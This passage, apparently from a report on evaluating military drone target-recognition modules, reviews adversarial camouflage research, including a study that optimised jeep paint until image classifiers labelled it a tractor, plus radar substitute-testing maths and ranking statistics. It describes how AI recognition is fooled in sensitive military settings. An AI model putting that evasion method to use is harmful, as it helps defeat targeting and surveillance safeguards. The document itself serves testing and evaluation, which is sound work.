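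Viewing angle matters because a flat panel seen from 60 degrees to one side looks only half as wide. Lighting can help either the weapon or its target. *Robustness of deep neural networks in engineering systems* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the civilian engineering review cited earlier by its Chinese title, describes research in which sunlight, headlights or a torch shining from certain directions made networks misread unaltered traffic signs. A module could fail in the same way on a plain truck at sunset, and a test using only painted vehicles would miss that failure.

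The camera then adjusts the exposure, reduces noise and compresses the video, and any of these steps can erase a brightness change of two levels. It may also sharpen edges, which could make a printed pattern more effective. Jin and colleagues add dropped frames and sensors whose clocks are out of sync, and a test on single pictures cannot include either.

Tracking over time matters because, as in the previous section, the same score per frame can lead to very different results. If a pattern deceives the module in 66 per cent of frames and each truck stays in view for 20 frames, the module could miss almost none of the trucks if the errors are scattered across frames, or as many as 66 per cent if the errors are concentrated on the same trucks.

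Another sensor may detect vehicles that the camera misses. If an infrared sensor misses 20 per cent of vehicles and its errors are independent of the camera's, both sensors will miss about 13 per cent. A net that hides both the vehicle's shape and its heat would remove much of the benefit of the second sensor.

Operators are harder to model. A soldier may notice that the module has labelled a truck as a tractor if he is watching the video, but not if he sees only the module's alerts. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study for the US Air Force, found that the effect of adversarial attacks on people working with AI was not well understood. The opponent will also adapt his patterns to what he learns, which a fixed set of pictures cannot reproduce.

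Some of these changes weaken an attack and others strengthen it, so a tester can't convert a digital score into a field score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

### A camouflaged car on a screen and on a turntable

A Chinese experiment measured one part of the gap. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* (2024), Duan, He and colleagues designed the all-round camouflage mentioned earlier as a challenge to the drone's one-fifth limit. Their program starts with a three-dimensional computer model of a jeep and draws it from random angles and distances, in varying light and against varying backgrounds. It runs each picture through four image classifiers, adjusts the paint to move their combined output towards "tractor", and repeats the cycle. It leaves the tyres, windows and lamps unchanged.

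The researchers tested the result in a simulated city built in Unity, a video game engine. They took 120 pictures of the jeep from all sides in bright light and 120 in dim light. The classifiers recognised the jeep in every picture when it had its original paint. The table gives the share of pictures of the camouflaged jeep that each classifier labelled as a tractor.

| Network | Did the researchers design the paint against it? | Bright light | Dim light |
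|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Yes | 89.2% | 75.0% |
| NASNet | No | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| DenseNet-169 | No | 71.7% | 15.8% |
| Xception-71 | No | 49.2% | 30.8% |

They also made a 3D-printed model of the camouflaged car, put it on a turntable and filmed it with a phone. In five videos under different lighting, Inception-v3 labelled the car as a tractor in 58 to 72 per cent of frames, or about 66 per cent on average. (The frame counts for the five videos add up to 2,122, not the 2,126 that the paper gives, but this makes no real difference to the average.)

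The matching simulated figures are the 89.2 and 75.0 per cent for Inception-v3, which average about 82. The attack therefore did 9 to 23 percentage points worse on the turntable than in simulation. This is the closest comparison in the paper, since the network, the paint and the target label are the same, but the light levels don't match exactly and the city scene has no counterpart on the turntable. The researchers also report no video of a printed car in ordinary paint, so the printing or the phone could have caused some of the errors, though they are unlikely to make a plain jeep look like a tractor in two-thirds of frames.

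The abstract gives a third figure, a 42 per cent success rate against Clarifai's commercial classification service. The researchers sent it 100 pictures of camouflaged cars without knowing anything about its model, and it labelled 42 of them as tractors. This test used no photographs of printed cars, so the difference between 42 and 66 per cent combines the effect of printing with that of the attacker's knowledge of the network. A fairer comparison for the 42 per cent is the average of about 55 per cent for the three networks in the table that the researchers hadn't used in their design, although Clarifai uses different labels from those networks.

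The paper reports no result for a printed car against an unfamiliar network, which is what an enemy who has never captured the drone would face.

All these figures count only the label "tractor" as a success. The networks sometimes called the car a lawnmower, a plough or a harvester, and the drone would lose the vehicle in those cases too. The 66 per cent figure therefore probably underestimates how often the paint caused a harmful error.

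The experiment is good evidence that digital tests find real defects. A program calculated the paint without any physical trial, and it still worked on a solid object filmed with an ordinary phone. The simulation also correctly predicted that the tractor paint would be less effective in dim light. It was less effective in the darker videos, probably because the phone captured less of the detail.

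Support for rankings is much weaker, even within the simulation. Of the three unfamiliar networks, Xception-71 resisted the tractor paint best in bright light and DenseNet-169 in dim light. With paint designed to look like a traffic light instead, Xception-71 fell from second in bright light to last in dim light. A buyer who compared the networks under one kind of light could not have predicted their order under the other. The researchers suggest that training data explains part of this, since the public picture collection on which such networks train shows tractors mostly in daylight and traffic lights often in the dark.

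In 60 pictures where obstacles partly hid the car, the tractor rate for Xception-71 was 71.7 per cent, higher than in either kind of light without obstacles. A tester might expect the attack to weaken when some of the paint is covered. The researchers thought that the obstacles might hide features that identify a jeep, such as its wheels.

The experiment is of little use for estimating performance in combat, and it is also dated. The journal received the paper in November 2022, and its networks come from work published between 2016 and 2018. These networks label a whole picture, whereas the drone has to search a scene for vehicles. Newer research on detectors has also found that digital and physical results differ. For example, the defence PAD, discussed in the previous section, improved detection on stored pictures but caused errors on photographs of printed patches.

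### Criticism of laboratory scores in 2026

Outside the weapons field, Chinese researchers Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, reviewed how well AI systems in critical infrastructure withstand disturbances and attacks, recover from them and improve afterwards. They found that most evaluations rely on measures such as accuracy, recall and attack success rate, which suit only the laboratory and cover one aspect of resilience at a time. Existing tests can't fully reproduce a disaster that corrupts the data, an intruder who disables a model or the sudden failure of a component.

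They propose a shared library of realistic, repeatable scenes, with attackers who adapt to the defence. They also want evaluations to report measures such as recovery time. For the drone, that might be the time it takes to produce a corrected module after a new pattern is discovered.

However, more realistic tests are harder to repeat. Testers can run a simulated dusk a thousand times, which they can't do with a real one, but the simulation includes only the effects that someone thought to program. Li, Xu and colleagues don't specify how realistic a scene must be for its results to count, which is what a tester would most need to know.

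The "robustness gap" that Jin and colleagues describe has several causes. Researchers usually consider small changes within a norm limit, while engineering systems face weather, worn sensors and misleading objects. An accuracy of 95 per cent counts as excellent in ordinary applications, but aerospace and automated driving often need more than 99.9999 per cent. Evaluations also depend on limited test sets and provide no proven safety margin.

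Digital tests are tempting because only they can supply enough trials to support the accuracy figure. Supporting a success rate of 99.9999 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million independent trials without a failure. A computer that handles 100 pictures a second could run them in just over eight hours, while a range that manages eight flights a day would need more than a thousand years. But the digital result would measure only the module's performance on pictures.

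The review also argues that a system can be right not to complete its task. A driverless car that judges a storm too severe should find somewhere safe to stop, even though it won't finish its journey. Similarly, a drone that reports "unable to identify" is more useful than one that wrongly reports an empty road, but a score based on correct labels counts both as errors.

The review gives no source for the 99.9999% figure, which isn't a requirement for any particular weapon. The gap is probably smaller for a reconnaissance drone whose crew checks its reports than for a missile that chooses its own target.

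In 2023, the National Academies reached a similar judgement about American research. They found that benchmark datasets were inadequate for simulating operational attacks, and that defences against known attacks were ineffective against new ones. But they thought attacks requiring free access to the model were unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protection, so some digital scores may be too pessimistic. They made an exception for attacks that an enemy develops on a model it can access and then transfers to one it can't, as with the tractor paint and NASNet.

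### Inferring real performance from substitute tests

Chinese radar testers have long had to predict results they can't measure, such as how well a jammer would hide an aircraft from an enemy radar they don't have. They test the jammer against a substitute radar with similar characteristics and convert the result, a method they call substitute equivalent reckoning (替代等效推算). *Test and evaluation method of netted radar blanket jamming distance* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended this method to groups of linked radars. Three of the five researchers worked at an electronic equipment test centre in Luoyang and a fourth in a PLA unit.

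The simplest version uses the way echoes and jamming weaken with distance. Let $R$ be the distance from the radar to the aircraft, $R_J$ the distance to the jammer, and $K$ a constant that combines the size of the target, the strength of the jammer and the radar's power and antenna gains. The ratio of echo to jamming is then

$$\frac{S}{J} = K\,\frac{R_J^2}{R^4}$$

If both radars need the same ratio to detect the aircraft, and the aircraft, the jammer and the distance $R_J$ stay the same, the enemy radar's detection distance follows from the substitute's:

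$$R_{\text{enemy}} = R_{\text{substitute}}\left(\frac{K_{\text{enemy}}}{K_{\text{substitute}}}\right)^{1/4}$$

Suppose the substitute first detects the jammed aircraft at 30 kilometres, and $K$ is 16 times as large for the enemy's radar. The fourth root of 16 is two, so the enemy's radar should detect the aircraft at 60 kilometres.

This calculation assumes that both radars need the same ratio for a given chance of detection. It also ignores receiver noise and assumes that the radar and the jammer point straight at each other. Li and colleagues wanted to drop the last assumption because an escort jammer flies beside the aircraft it protects and lies in a different direction from each radar in a group.

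The testers therefore simulate the substitute group of radars and the enemy's group in the same layout. In an invented example, the substitute group detects the aircraft at 30 kilometres in the field. In the simulation, that group has a 60 per cent chance of detecting the aircraft at that distance, and the enemy's group has the same chance at 45 kilometres. The testers conclude that the enemy would detect the aircraft at 45 kilometres.

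The simulation treats the radars' detections as independent, so two radars that each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a target have a 75 per cent chance together. If the same burst of jamming blinds both, the true chance is still 50 per cent.

Any such inference depends on how well the model behind it has been checked. Li and colleagues accept their simulation if its results for the substitute radars are close to the field results, but they don't say how close. *The research of radar intercepted distance by equivalent test* (Zeng, 2021), from an institute that also helped draft CICC's reliability standard, uses a stricter check. It calculates the distance at which an enemy's listening equipment would pick up a radar and compares the result with flight-test data. The error was 7.26 per cent, within the 10 per cent that the test plan allowed.

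At the other extreme, *Equivalent Calculation Method for Radar Detection Performance Test* (Liu, Zhang and Fu, 2012) proposed a way to infer a radar's performance without testing the real system. Liu, Zhang and Fu combined a predictive model with simulated tests and checked the method on simulated examples. Those checks show that the calculation is consistent, but a real radar could still behave differently from the model. Their measure of how far a substitute test differs from the real one, which they treat as the basis for any inference, is more useful to other fields.

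Whether this method works for learned models depends on what the tester replaces. It works for radar because a known equation with a few measurable quantities links the two systems, but no such equation links two neural networks. In the simulated city, dim light reduced the tractor paint's success rate against NASNet from 86.7 to 76.7 per cent, a ratio of 0.88. A tester who used NASNet as a substitute for DenseNet-169 would apply that ratio to DenseNet-169's 71.7 per cent and predict about 63 per cent in dim light, but the actual figure was 15.8 per cent.

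The drone's testers can run the network itself because they have the delivered build, but they lack the enemy's vehicles, territory and weather. Physics provides equations for simulating some of these. Testers can calculate how many pixels a truck covers at three kilometres, how far haze reduces contrast and how much a moving camera blurs the picture. They can then produce pictures with those properties and run the real module on them. They still have to show that the module reacts to these pictures as it would to the real scene.

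Testing whether digital scores predict performance in flight requires a check like Zeng's, with the allowed error fixed in advance. The test master plan might, for example, require the predicted detection rate for each pattern to be within ten percentage points of the rate in flight. The check would be more expensive than it was for the radar, because each flight yields only a hit or a miss instead of a measured distance. With 30 flights and a true rate of 80 per cent, chance can shift the result by about 14 points either way. Reducing that to ten points takes about 62 flights. The check would still cover only the patterns and conditions that the testers flew.

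### Five systems in two rankings

Testers can check whether digital scores rank modules correctly by ranking several modules on stored data, flying them all against the same painted vehicles, and comparing the two rankings.

| System | Digital rank | Field rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
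| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With $n$ systems and differences $d_i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6$$

A correlation of 0.6 across five systems is weak evidence that digital scores predict field performance, even though the two best systems in the field are also the two best on stored data. Five systems can finish in 120 different orders, and 21 of those give a correlation of 0.6 or more. If the digital and field rankings were unrelated, the testers would see a correlation at least this high 17.5 per cent of the time.

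With five systems, that chance falls below 5 per cent only if the correlation reaches 0.9, which means the two rankings can differ by at most one swap between neighbouring systems. With nine systems, a correlation of 0.6 would be just enough. Few programmes will have nine competing modules to fly, but testers could add earlier versions of the same module or research models that nobody intends to buy.

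The field ranking is uncertain too. If B finds 62 per cent of vehicles and A finds 60, then 30 flights each can't show which is better, and another set of flights might well reverse their order. So a low correlation between the digital and field rankings can result from too few flights as well as from a poor digital test. Testers should report the detection rates and their margins of error alongside the ranks.

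Averages can also hide where the two tests disagree. System C comes third on stored data and last in the field. If testers found that C fails only at long range, they could add distant vehicles to the stored pictures and repeat the comparison. They would need new flights for this, because a match with the five results they used to adjust the digital test would not show that it can predict others.

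### Digital tests as an early filter

Digital tests are worth using as a filter if they remove more bad modules than good ones and cost less than flight-testing every module. This is the best case for them, and it doesn't depend on accurate rankings or failure rates.

Suppose a contractor trains 100 versions of the drone's module, 20 of which are good enough to pass in flight. A digital test passes 18 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80. The test is not very accurate, since it passes three in ten of the bad versions, but it leaves only 42 versions to fly and raises the share of good ones among them from 20 to 43 per cent. At 30 flights per version, the contractor avoids 1,740 flights and discards two good versions.

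Digital tests can also repeat the same conditions more exactly than any range test. Duan and colleagues showed every network the same 120 views of the same car, which made their comparison fair and easy to repeat. When a module fails on a stored picture, engineers can rerun that picture, changing one thing at a time to look for the cause. Zhong and colleagues repeated a cycle of modelling, testing and verification to make their digital models of equipment more credible. Dang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Digital Application of Equipment System Test and Evaluation*, used two typical test scenarios to check the digital models in a satellite example. Neither check shows how a network would respond to paint an enemy designed to fool it, but a robustness test could use the cycle that Zhong and colleagues used.

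A filter can do harm if it rejects modules for weaknesses that an enemy could never exploit, such as small pixel changes that require access to the drone's processor. The filter should therefore use only patterns that someone could print or paint, and the digital pass mark should be lower than the one for flights, since an attack may be weaker outside the computer. If the minimum in flight is 80 per cent, the contractor might discard only modules that score below 60 per cent on stored pictures. The rest would still have to pass the hardware and flight tests.

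A more serious danger is that everyone comes to trust the digital filter because nobody sees its mistakes. If testers fly only the modules that passed, they never learn whether the rejected ones would have done well. They should fly a few rejects each year and record each module's digital and field results together. After nine or ten modules, they would have enough pairs to start checking whether the digital ranking predicts field results for that camera and that kind of target.
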